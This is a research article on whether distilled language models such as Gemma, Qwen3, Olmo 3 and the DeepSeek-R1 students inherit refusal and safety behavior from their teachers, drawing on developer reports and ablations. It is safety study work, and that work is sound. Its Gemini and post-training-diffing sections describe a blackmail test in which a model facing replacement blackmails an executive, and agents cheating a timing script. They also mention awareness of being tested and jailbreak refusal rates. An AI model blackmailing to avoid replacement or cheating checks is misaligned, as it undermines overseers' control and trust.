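Google put some Gemma 3 models through one last round of distillation to make compressed versions that need less memory. It trained each model further, typically for 5,000 steps, using the probabilities from its uncompressed checkpoint as targets. Tests of a compressed Gemma 3 therefore measure the behavior of a student of the finished model.

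In the older Gemma 2 family, the 27B model is a poor control for the distilled 2B and 9B models, even though Google pretrained it by ordinary next-token prediction. It is three times the size of the 9B model and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, against 8 trillion for the 9B and 2 trillion for the 2B. The 27B model also had a teacher in post-training, where Google describes one recipe for the whole family that takes SFT responses mostly from a larger model and adds on-policy distillation. Google then averaged models from several runs with different settings to produce the released models.

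The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which Google published in July 2026, describes Gemma 4's pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, with a new mode for written-out reasoning as the significant change. It never mentions distillation or a teacher. Since Google distilled every Gemma 3 model, "similar" probably means that it distilled these too, but the report doesn't confirm this. Google also says that it trained the 12B model "from scratch". In the Gemma 2 report, that phrase meant without distillation, but here it introduces a new design without separate encoders for images and sound, and it doesn't indicate whether Google used a teacher.

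Mistral discloses more about its teachers, but its method makes "not distilled" hard to define. To make the 14B Ministral 3 model, Mistral removed layers from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1, narrowed the rest, and trained the result on the original's probabilities. It then cut down and trained the 14B model in the same way to make the 8B, and the 8B to make the 3B. The students therefore had some of the teacher's weights before they were trained on its outputs. Training the cut-down 14B model on plain text instead would remove the teacher's probabilities but keep its weights. Starting from random weights would remove both, but the model would need far more training to catch up.

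The Ministral 3 models for ordinary chat then went through SFT with logit-level distillation from Mistral Medium 3, which *Ministral 3* sometimes calls Mistral Medium 3.1. In the preference optimization that followed, each student wrote two responses to a prompt, and a reward model estimated which one people would prefer. Mistral describes this stage as a way to match human preferences and prevent responses that never end. The stage may have included safety prompts, but *Ministral 3* doesn't mention any.

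Qwen3's smaller models are the closest in the table to a student with no safety training of its own. Alibaba post-trained its largest models in four stages: SFT on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, further SFT to add direct answers, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Six smaller models went through none of these stages. Alibaba trained them first on text written by teacher models, then by on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes no later stage for them.

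These students' refusals still can't all be credited to their teachers. Alibaba labeled over 30 trillion tokens of pretraining data for safety and other qualities, then used the labels to filter and combine the data, which may have made all Qwen3 models somewhat more cautious. It is also unclear how the teachers learned to refuse. Alibaba lists instruction following, formatting, user preference, tool use and specialized tasks as the aims of the teachers' final reinforcement learning, but does not list safety separately.

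Alibaba also omits details of the distillation itself. As *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* notes, it does not specify how it approximated the comparison between the teacher's and student's probabilities, for example by using only the most likely tokens. It also does not state the direction of the divergence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later Alibaba family of models that handle images, gives even less detail. It repeats the two-phase recipe but does not name the teacher in its account of the distillation.

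### What the ablations measure

An ablation is a comparison in which a developer changes one part of a recipe and keeps the rest the same. Google DeepMind's ablations for Gemma 3 cover the attention layers, memory use, long documents, image handling and the size of the teacher. Only the last concerns distillation. Google compared students trained with a small teacher and with a large one by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The small teacher gave better results in short training runs and the large one in long runs. The checklist's second-teacher arm makes the same kind of comparison, but perplexity doesn't show which student would refuse a harmful request.

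For the previous generation, Google had already trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once by next-token prediction and once by distillation from a 7B model. The average over three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it. In a second comparison, distillation lowered perplexity by about 2 at each of three sizes, from 23 to 21 for the smallest model and from 17 to 15 for the largest. A refusal test on these models would have been hard to interpret because they were only pretrained. To learn about safety, Google would have had to give both 2B models the same post-training and test them again.

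Alibaba's comparison started later in training, when a refusal test makes more sense. Alibaba took one 8B checkpoint that had already learned from text generated by the teacher models and continued training it in two ways, using only math and coding prompts.

| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 (math) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output imitation only | 55.0 | 42.0 | not given |
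| Output imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Output imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

All three models start from the same checkpoint, so the differences between them come from the last training stage. Refusal scores for them would have shown whether training on math weakens refusals less when a teacher scores each token. The scores could not have shown the teacher's whole contribution, because all three models had already imitated its text.

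Alibaba also tested Qwen3-32B, one of the teachers, after each of its last three training stages. The tests covered general tasks, instruction following, tool use, knowledge, math and coding. One in-house test checked whether the model notices that a question rests on a false premise, and its score in reasoning mode rose from 50.4 to 68.1 across those stages. This test may be the closest in the set to a safety measure, but it is only loosely related to safety.

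Mistral came closest to measuring a residual teacher effect. *Ministral 3* describes three comparisons between teachers:

- In pretraining the 14B model, Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher than the stronger Mistral Medium 3.
- In pretraining the 3B model, a teacher that had gone through post-training was better than one that had only been through pretraining. The difference was large in math and coding, small in tasks with images and negligible in knowledge.
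- In SFT, a version of Mistral Medium 3 that had gone through preference tuning was always a substantially better teacher than a version with only SFT. Mistral adds that the gains persist after the student's own preference tuning.

The last comparison has nearly the right design. Two students learn from teachers that had different amounts of alignment training, and a difference between the students remains after both get their own preference training. But Mistral gives no figures for that difference, and its published benchmarks cover general knowledge, math, coding, images and chat quality, not safety. If the teacher's preference tuning included refusals, testing the same two students on harmful requests would have measured how much of the teacher's refusal training persisted in them.

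Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge of benchmark questions passed to students through a teacher's text, but a trained habit of refusing mostly did not. It is therefore risky to assume that refusal persists because capability does. Mistral's result is a reason to run the same experiment on safety behavior, but only weak evidence about its outcome.

### What the safety tests measure

Google DeepMind tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with many synthetic prompts designed to provoke violations of its safety policies, and human raters judged the answers. The Gemma 3 report calls the violation rate low but gives no figure. Google also used multiple-choice questions to test the models' knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards, and concluded that they have little. This test measures capability, so a model with a low score can still answer every dangerous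 question poorly instead of refusing.

The report on Gemma 2 gives more numbers, all for finished models. Human raters compared each model's answers to safety prompts with GPT-4o's. With ties counted as half a win, the 2B model scored 57.5%, the 9B 57.8% and the 27B 55%, against 42.8% for the older Gemma 1.1 7B. The 2B and 9B, which had a teacher in pretraining, did slightly better than the 27B, which did not, and all three did much better than their predecessor. Neither comparison is strong evidence about distillation. The first difference is only a few points and is confounded by model size and amount of training. The second also reflects new post-training data and a much larger reward model.

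The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* claims major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals, but gives no rates. Google ran these tests without safety filters, so filters can't explain the results. The results still don't show how much of the model's behavior comes from the teacher, the starting model or the student's own safety training.

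The *Qwen3 Technical Report* labels one group of benchmarks "Alignment Tasks", which readers may mistake for safety tests. These benchmarks measure instruction following, how well answers match human preferences on general topics, and writing quality, so a model could score high on them whatever its refusal rate.

Olmo 3 is the exception among the six. Ettinger and colleagues report safety benchmarks for the 7B reasoning and instruct versions after SFT, after DPO and for the final model. They tracked one set of benchmarks during development and added four others for the final evaluation, which gives some protection against a recipe that works only on the development benchmarks. The scores from each stage can show a decline that a final score would hide, but they can't show how much the teacher contributed, because every version tested had already gone through SFT.

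Academic researchers have run the missing comparison at small scale. Shang and colleagues compared their distilled students with a student that had its own safety training and no teacher, all with 1.7 billion parameters. After further training on math problems, the student that had learned from a safety-pretrained teacher's text could be less robust than the one with no teacher. Without this comparison, a developer might have seen the distilled student's low initial compliance with harmful requests and concluded that its very safe teacher had helped.

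### Why developers rarely isolate the teacher's contribution

None of the developers explains why its report lacks a safety comparison with an undistilled student. What the companies wrote supports some of the likely reasons, but others are guesses.

Of the possible reasons for omitting an undistilled control, the compute it would require has the most support. Alibaba reports that distilling a small model takes about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process. An undistilled control with its own four-stage training would therefore take about ten times as many GPU hours as the post-training of the model Alibaba released. Mistral trained Ministral 3 on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3, and credits its pruning and distillation method for the saving. Both companies give lower compute as a reason to distill. Compute probably also explains the missing control,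 but this is an inference.

The compute needed for a pretraining control depends heavily on the student's size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so repeating Gemma 3 27B's pretraining without a teacher would take about 290 times the compute of the undistilled 2B model that Google trained for its Gemma 2 ablation. Repeating Gemma 3 1B's pretraining would take only about 1.5 times the compute of that 2B model, so a company that could run the Gemma 2 ablation could also run the control for its smallest model.

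Limited compute also can't explain why the student models that developers did train for comparisons have no published refusal scores. Running a few hundred prompts through a finished 8B model takes a trivial amount of compute compared with 1,800 GPU hours of training.

Google DeepMind says it chose a "streamlined" set of evaluations for Gemma 3 to balance development speed against targeted safety testing. It also follows a heuristic that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. This is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, since a weaker model usually knows less. It works less well for refusal, because a small student can lack the large model's caution as well as its knowledge. The heuristic depends there on the student inheriting that caution, which an experiment with separate arms would test.

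The purpose of a release evaluation probably matters at least as much, though no developer says so. A company deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how often the finished model breaks its policies. If the rate is low enough, the company can publish without knowing which training stage made it low. Knowing where the behavior came from becomes useful when the company plans its next model and must decide whether to work on the teacher or on each student. It may study that question privately. Google has traced unwanted traits in a Gemini model to the teacher's answers on particular prompts, so it may have done similar work on Gemma and left it out of the Gemma reports.

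Separating inherited safety behavior from the student's own safety training would be harder and less informative if teacher and student learned from the same data. Google trains Gemma to follow the same safety policies as Gemini. Gemma 3 also uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer, and logit-level distillation is simplest when teacher and student share one. Both facts are consistent with Gemma 3 having a Gemini teacher, but they don't prove it. If the teacher was a Gemini model, it and the student may have learned from overlapping safety data. To separate the two influences, Google would then need an independent set of safety examples, a set it doesn't need for building a product.

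Legal and commercial caution may explain why some developers don't name their teacher models. Naming a teacher reveals part of the training method to competitors and could invite questions about the data behind it. There is little evidence for this motive. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives Alibaba credit on only 3 of its first 16 questions, all of them about data. Those three cover the models that generated synthetic data, the purpose of that data and the total amount of data. The scores show what Alibaba left out, but not why. Mistral and Alibaba do name teachers, so any such caution is not universal. A company that wanted to keep its teacher secret could still publish refusal rates for students trained with and without it.

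### What released checkpoints let outsiders test

Google, Mistral and Alibaba have all released pretrained checkpoints alongside finished models. An outside researcher can distill one copy of such a checkpoint, leave another alone, and then give both the same safety training. The distillation step is affordable. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports using Qwen3-8B to teach the pretrained 1.7B and 8B Qwen3 models. The researchers limited a full on-policy run with the 8B student to seven days on eight A100 GPUs, about 1,340 GPU hours. They compared the untouched checkpoint with students from output imitation and two forms of on-policy distillation, testing math, science and general knowledge. This comparison already had most of the arms of a safety study, and the researchers would have needed to add only the safety training and refusal tests.

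Such an experiment measures what the researcher's own distillation does to the released checkpoint. It can't measure the effect of the original teacher in pretraining, because that effect is already present in every arm. All of Gemma 3's pretrained checkpoints learned from a teacher, and Ministral 3's also took their initial weights from one. The pretrained Qwen3 models had no teacher in the formal sense, but Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for their pretraining, so the Qwen3 models had imitated an earlier family of assistants before post-training began. The pretrained Gemma 2 27B is a cleaner starting point, since Google used no teacher for its pretraining, though it takes the most compute to train of the Gemma 2 models.

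Comparing a pretrained checkpoint with the finished model takes even less work, but it can't separate the effects of the training stages in between. For Gemma 3, those stages include distillation from the instruction-tuned teacher, safety SFT and reinforcement learning. Only Google has the intermediate models. Outsiders can't repeat the stages either, because they don't know which model was the teacher and don't have the safety data. They could get further with Qwen3, since Alibaba has released the teachers' weights, but they would still have to guess the prompts and the exact loss.

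Researchers can learn much more about Olmo 3's safety because its developer released the intermediate training stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports tests of twelve of its 7B checkpoints. On SORRY-Bench, the rate of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model, 8.9% for the reasoning version after SFT, and 7.6% for the reasoning version at the end of training. On AILuminate, the corresponding rates were 35.4%, 13.8% and 15.3%. Most of the improvement over the base model had therefore happened by the end of SFT, the stage in which the reasoning version imitated QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

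The instruct version improved even more in its own SFT stage, to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% on AILuminate, which weakens the case for crediting those two teachers. The two versions trained on different data with different objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, as the researchers warn, or the effect of the teachers. SFT also teaches a base model to answer as an assistant at the same time as it trains on any safety examples in the data. Some of the twelve checkpoints belong to a branch called RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their post-training involved no imitation, but it used different data and objectives, so they are a poor match for the other versions.

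Separating these influences requires both the checkpoints and the training recipe, and Olmo 3's developers published both. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how pretraining text about AI affects alignment, reproduced the recipe's SFT stage, with 2.1 million examples, and its DPO stage, with 150,000 pairs, and left out only the reinforcement learning. The published breakdown gives a count for each dataset. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples and 2,203 of the DPO pairs. With such a list, an outsider can remove the safety examples from both stages, or keep the prompts and have another model answer them, and then train the comparison models that the developer did not.

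## Comparing a model before and after each training stage

A developer that saves a copy of its model after every training stage can run the same safety tests on each copy and credit each change in the results to the stage in between. If $B_k$ is the refusal rate after stage $k$, the effect of that stage is

$$\Delta_k = B_k - B_{k-1},$$

and the effects of all the stages add up to the total change between the starting model and the finished one. The design needs no extra training, so it takes far less compute than building separate arms.

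A stage comparison shows when a behavior appeared, but not why. SFT on a teacher's answers introduces the teacher's refusals along with a particular choice of prompts, a chat format and often a habit of reasoning before answering. Any of these could change how the model responds to a harmful request, and another teacher's answers might have had the same effect. The size of the change can also be misleading. In the earlier example with invented rates, a stage comparison would attribute 40 points to distillation, even though a student that skipped distillation would have finished only 2 points lower.

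To find the cause, a researcher has to rerun the stage with one thing changed. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* describes such an experiment on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The researchers compared the checkpoints before and after DPO and saw that a harmful behavior had emerged during that stage. They ranked the DPO examples, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected responses, and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They also reran it on the unmodified data as a control.

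### Gemini with supervised fine-tuning only

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, asks how much of Gemini's safety behavior is in place before reinforcement learning. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them only on the Gemini SFT mixture. It then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages, on five groups of tests:

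- ODCV, a benchmark of whether AI agents violate constraints in pursuit of a required outcome.
- Alignment dilemmas adapted from Petri, a tool in which one model probes another, and cut down to a single prompt each. An autorater, or judge model, counted how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware of being in a test.
- Harmful prompts, to measure unsafe responses, and harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure over-refusal.
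- A programming task in which the model had to optimize its solution to an algorithmic problem, with a timing script in a file it could not edit. An autorater counted the attempts in which the model cheated.
- 50,000 random, anonymized user prompts from the free tier of Google's AI Studio. Autoraters searched the models' reasoning and responses for a list of unwanted behaviors.

The SFT-only and production models had very similar scores across the tests. The post gives the rates only in a bar chart, with 95% confidence intervals. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. It had not expected this and now plans to intervene at the SFT stage. It warns against extending the claim to other model families and notes that future Gemini versions may differ.

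One reader of the post suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case the result would apply to Gemini's training but wouldn't show that reinforcement learning has little effect on safety in general. The same reader thought the Petri tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. This is plausible, because a single prompt can't reveal behavior that develops over a conversation, and Google's models are known to have at least one such behavior.

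Another reader asked how the pretrained models would score without SFT. The comparison didn't test this, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT. Pretraining could matter a good deal, since SafeLM was much more robust than SmolLM2 after identical safety post-training. Others asked whether the team had used exactly the production data and settings, and whether "SFT" included every stage with a cross-entropy loss, even fine-tuning on the outputs of a model running under a system prompt. The second question is directly relevant to inheritance because that kind of fine-tuning is distillation.

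The user-log results deserve particular caution. Google DeepMind says that many of the autoraters' positive labels are probably false, which can hide large relative differences when the behavior is rare. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1.0% of its responses and the other in 0.5%. An autorater that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other responses would report 2.9% and 2.4%, so the twofold difference would look small on a bar chart.

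If the main result holds, whether Gemini inherited its safety behavior from a teacher depends mostly on who wrote the SFT answers. Where teacher models wrote them, the student could have inherited much of its safety behavior by imitating their outputs. Comparing the model before and after each training stage can't settle this, because the results would look the same if people had written every answer. The same team's experiment, which changes the teacher on selected prompts, is a more direct test.

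### Distress in Gemma

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied a trait that a single-prompt test would miss. When a user keeps rejecting its answers, Gemma 3 27B sometimes berates itself, says it is giving up, or lapses into strings of emoticons. The researchers use "distress" to describe only the language in these responses and take no position on whether the model feels anything.

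Their tests gave the model a task and then repeatedly rejected its answers over three to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and others were factual questions, opinion questions or real user prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration expressed in about 4,000 responses per model on a scale of 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high. A second judge's scores were within one point of Sonnet's for 78% of a sample of responses.

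Across the tests, an average of 35% of Gemma 3 27B's responses showed high frustration. The share passed 70% by the end of the eight-turn test. No tested model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families reached 1%. The user's rejection seems to matter more than the failure itself. According to the online summary of *Gemma Needs Help*, frustration fell to near zero when the user answered "Ok" instead of rejecting the solution, even on the impossible puzzles.

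To find out when the trait arose, Soligo and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 32B. A pretrained model doesn't reliably respond to chat messages, so they gave every model the beginning of a response and scored its continuation. They took these beginnings from 20 frustrated responses by the instruction-tuned Gemma, ten to puzzles and ten to text questions. They cut all 20 at the first emotional words, and also made a shorter version of each puzzle response by cutting it after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared. Claude then paraphrased the openings so that Gemma's style would not give it an advantage, and each model continued each opening 50 times.

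The pretrained models were broadly similar. On the text questions, 14% of OLMo's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. Post-training lowered frustration in OLMo and Qwen but raised it in Gemma. From the neutral puzzle openings, 2% of the pretrained Gemma's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 6% for the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0% for the instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

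The increase from 2% to 6% is the weakest result in the study. It is a change from about 10 to about 30 continuations out of 500, all from ten openings, so one or two puzzles could account for it. The openings also came from responses in which the instruction-tuned Gemma had become distressed, which makes finding distress in that model again more likely. The conclusion that post-training separated the families is better supported because the rejection tests used no borrowed openings and found a very large gap between the instruction-tuned models.

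Google used distillation in both the pretraining and post-training of Gemma 3. The pretrained Gemma was no more prone to distress than models from other companies, so distillation in pretraining probably did not pass on the trait. The effect of distillation in post-training is harder to isolate, because Google combined it with other training and outsiders have no checkpoints from in between. Gemini's similar distress is equally consistent with a Gemini teacher passing on the trait and with Google training both families on similar data or with similar rewards.

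Soligo and colleagues say they can't isolate what amplifies the trait without Google's training details or checkpoints. A reply in the discussion under the summary of *Gemma Needs Help* suggests studying which part of OLMo's post-training suppresses the trait, and comparing the two Gemma versions' output probabilities in the same frustrated contexts. If the probabilities matched, the distress might be a return to pretrained behavior rather than something post-training taught.

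The researchers also tried to reduce the distress through training. They added reassuring sentences to the user's messages, collected Gemma's responses, kept only the calm ones, and deleted the reassurance from the prompts. SFT on 650 of these responses, mixed with 500 ordinary instruction examples, did not reduce frustration, and one variant slightly increased it. DPO on 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to the same question, cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The effect carried over from number puzzles to the other kinds of question, and scores on tests of math, reasoning and emotional understanding did not drop.

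Both methods used calm text from the same model, so the choice of training method alone can determine whether a trait goes away. The repair doesn't show where the trait came from, because preference training could suppress a habit whatever its origin. The repair was also incomplete. When the researchers had the DPO-trained model continue from a point deep in an extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, which was less than for the original instruction-tuned Gemma and about the same as for the pretrained one.

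Newer versions may not share the problem. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, Dhoot, Shah and Africa (2026) report failing to provoke the behavior in a newer Gemma, though they think varying the number of turns or the injected content is worth trying.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Olmo 3 has the checkpoints that Gemma lacks. The table combines two sets of tests on its 7B models. The unsafe-answer rates come from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The safety average comes from Ettinger and colleagues and covers six benchmarks that also penalize refusing harmless requests.

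| Olmo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Developer's safety average (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | not given |
| Reasoning, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 65.8 |
| Reasoning, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 67.7 |
| Reasoning, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 70.7 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 89.5 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 89.9 |
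| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 87.6 |

Even the direction of a stage's effect depends on the test. DPO made both versions less safe on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate but slightly safer on the developer's average. An average can also hide large changes that cancel out. The developer's average fell by only 1.9 points between SFT and the final instruct model, but refusal of prompts built on the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak fell from 90.0% to 75.2%, while the HarmBench safety score rose from 87.7 to 94.9. The share of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model answered also rose, from 88.1% to 98.0%.

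The reasoning version of Olmo had two SFT teachers. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for the safety prompts, while QwQ-32B mainly wrote those for math, coding and precise instructions. R1 is therefore the more likely source of any refusals that Olmo learned by imitation. The three safety datasets supplied about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4%. The improvement over the base model may also partly reflect a change in testing, because the base model received the requests as plain text to continue and the later versions received them in a chat format.

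Olmo 3's RL-Zero models were post-trained without imitation. On SORRY-Bench, the base model's unsafe-answer rate was 39.0%, while the RL-Zero models' rates ranged from 10.3% for the one trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. The lowest rate is close to the 8.9% of the reasoning version after SFT, so unsafe answers can fall sharply without a teacher's refusals to imitate. Some of that fall may come from useless answers, which the judge counts as safe.

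The stages after SFT also involve outside models. For the reasoning version's DPO, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response in each pair from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. About 6% of the prompts came from safety datasets. The pairing relies on the difference in the models' general capability, so the preferred response to a harmful request is not guaranteed to be the safer one. This may help explain why DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers, but nobody has tested that explanation.

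Reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts in math, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. By default, Qwen3-32B scored the chat responses, so the later stages aren't purely Olmo's own training.

At 32 billion parameters, this same reinforcement learning coincided with a large safety gain. The developers first stopped after 750 steps, when the model's safety average was 68.8, and later continued to 2,300 steps, when it reached 83.6. In the WildJailbreak test, the model went from refusing 25.6% of harmful jailbreak prompts to refusing 71.7%. It also went from answering 99.7% of the harmless ones to answering 92.3%, so some of the gain came from broader caution. The checkpoints show when the change happened, but its cause is unclear. Safety prompts may have entered through the chat data, part of which came from the training set of an earlier model, Tülu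 3, whose developers had used such prompts. Alternatively, Qwen3-32B may have given refusals high scores. Whatever the cause, reinforcement learning mattered much more for this model's safety than it seems to have for Gemini's.

Writing out reasoning can affect a model's safety even when its weights stay the same, which complicates comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning versions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* tested Qwen3 models of four sizes with their reasoning mode on and off. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe final answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase, at 8B, was not statistically significant. If a training stage teaches a model to reason before it answers, some of the change in safety may come from the reasoning itself rather than from anything the teacher wrote about harm.

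### The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

The simplest case for a stage comparison is a student with no training after distillation. DeepSeek released six such models in 2025. The company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on responses generated with its large reasoning model, R1, and added no reinforcement learning. The difference between a student and its starting model is the effect of that one fine-tuning stage.

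The comparison requires the right starting model, and sources differ on which models DeepSeek used. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists an instruction-tuned starting model for each of the six distilled models. DeepSeek's model listing has one only for the 70B model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For the other five, it lists the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and four Qwen2.5 models, the two smallest of which specialize in math.

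Researchers have tested three of the students alongside general-purpose, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The 1.5B results come from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* and the others from Ettinger and colleagues.

| Size | Measure | R1-distilled student | Qwen2.5 instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | 58.2% | 5.7% |
| 1.5B | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | 55.2% | 10.8% |
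| 7B | Safety average (higher is safer) | 54.0 | 73.4 |
| 32B | Safety average (higher is safer) | 63.6 | 82.2 |

The students are less safe in every row of the table. At 1.5B, the gap is far larger than the effect of turning on reasoning in any of the Qwen3 models. But if DeepSeek's list is right, none of the Qwen models in the table is the exact model a student started from, so the gaps don't measure the effect of distillation.

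The 32B pair shows why this matters, because its scores are consistent with distillation having made the student either less safe or safer. If the student began as the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, its score fell by 18.6 points when it was trained to imitate R1. If it began as the pretrained version, the table compares Alibaba's post-training of that model with DeepSeek's. Pretrained models often comply with harmful requests, as the Olmo 3 base model did, so in that case distillation may even have made the student safer.

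Another confound is that the two smallest students started from math-specialized models, which may have had weak safety behavior before distillation from R1. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* also tested another small reasoning model, VibeThinker-1.5B, which gave unsafe answers to 53.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, nearly as many as the R1 student of the same size. High rates like these are therefore weak evidence of R1's influence specifically.

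Two models that learned from R1 can have similar safety averages but differ widely on individual benchmarks. The 32B reasoning version of Olmo 3, which also learned its safety answers from R1, had a safety average of 64.8 after SFT, close to the distilled Qwen's 63.6. But Olmo refused only 16.7% of the "Do Anything Now" prompts, compared with 46.0% for the distilled Qwen. Olmo was much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, scoring 93.0 on the XSTest benchmark against Qwen's 78.1.

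Later safety training can repair much of the weakness. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* cites a result for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety reasoning examples. SFT on them raised the 7B R1 student's average safety rate on four test suites from 45.4% to 93.3%. As with Gemma's distress, the repair doesn't show whether the weakness came from the teacher or the starting model.

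The 70B student offers the cleanest test of the six because both lists name Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already had safety training, as its starting model. Giving the same harmful requests to the student and the starting model would show how much of the starting model's refusal behavior survived fine-tuning on R1's responses. Testing a third model, made by fine-tuning the starting model on its own answers to the distillation prompts, would show how much of any loss came from fine-tuning itself.

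## Changing the teacher while keeping the prompts fixed

In June 2026, Google DeepMind ran the checklist's second-teacher comparison by training copies of a Gemini model on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The comparison was part of a method the company calls "post-training diffing".

The experiment grew out of a practical failure. Google DeepMind had already found that Gemini models with only SFT behave much like the production versions, so deleting bad examples from the SFT data looked like a natural way to remove bad behavior. In practice it often worked surprisingly badly. The team looked for the reason in three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and Olmo 3 doesn't:

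- Negative emotion. The score is an autorater's average rating, from 0 to 10, in a version of the repeated-rejection test from Soligo and colleagues.
- Date confusion. The model summarizes documents dated 2026, over 800 prompts, and the score is the share of responses that express doubt that the year is really 2026.
- Blackmail. The model works as a company's email agent, learns that it is about to be replaced, and comes across evidence of an executive's affair. The score is the share of responses in which it blackmails someone. Google DeepMind itself calls the scenario highly contrived.

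### Exchanging prompts and answers between two pipelines

Post-training diffing needs two SFT pipelines with different starting models, prompts and answers, only one of which produces the trait. Here the pipelines were those of Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3. The researchers exchange one ingredient at a time:

1. They train the pretrained Gemini on Olmo's prompts with Olmo's original answers. If the trait still appears, Gemini's SFT answers are not needed to produce it. Either pretraining fixed the trait, or neither set of prompts covers the tested situation and the model falls back on habits from pretraining. If the trait disappears, pretraining alone is not enough to cause it.
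2. They train the pretrained Gemini on Olmo's prompts again, this time with answers from a finished Gemini model. If the trait appears, Gemini's own SFT prompts are not needed for it. If it disappears, the result is ambiguous. The prompts may matter, but the new answers may also differ from those in Gemini's real SFT data, or the trait may come from answers to prompts that only Google's data contains.
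3. If the trait appears in step 2 but not in step 1, the answers must be the cause, since nothing else differs between the two runs. The researchers then train on mixtures of the two sets of answers to find out which ones matter. (Google DeepMind's own description of this step has the two outcomes the wrong way round.)

The team has not yet tried changing the answers to Gemini's own SFT prompts, which would be the most direct test of the pipeline Google uses.

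Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filtering fails. They make different predictions about what the trait should follow when the ingredients change.

| Explanation | The trait should follow |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild forms of the trait, and the student extends them to stronger ones | The answers |
| Subliminal learning passes on the trait through unrelated text | The answers, if teacher and student share a starting model |
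| The answers identify the assistant as Gemini, and the student adopts other habits it associates with Gemini from pretraining | The answers |
| The remaining answers together suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait | The answers |
| The SFT prompts leave the tested situation open, so the student falls back on pretraining | The prompts and the starting model |
| Certain prompts lead to strange generalization whoever answers them | The prompts |
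| Pretraining fixed the trait, and any SFT would bring it out | The starting model |

The third and fourth explanations come from the "persona selection model", the view that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that later training selects one that fits the data. Deleting the worst examples may leave many others that select the same character.

### Which traits followed the teacher

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made four training sets from them. One kept the original answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. In each of the other three, a single new teacher answered every prompt. The new teachers were Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1. The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set and also ran the three tests on the new teachers.

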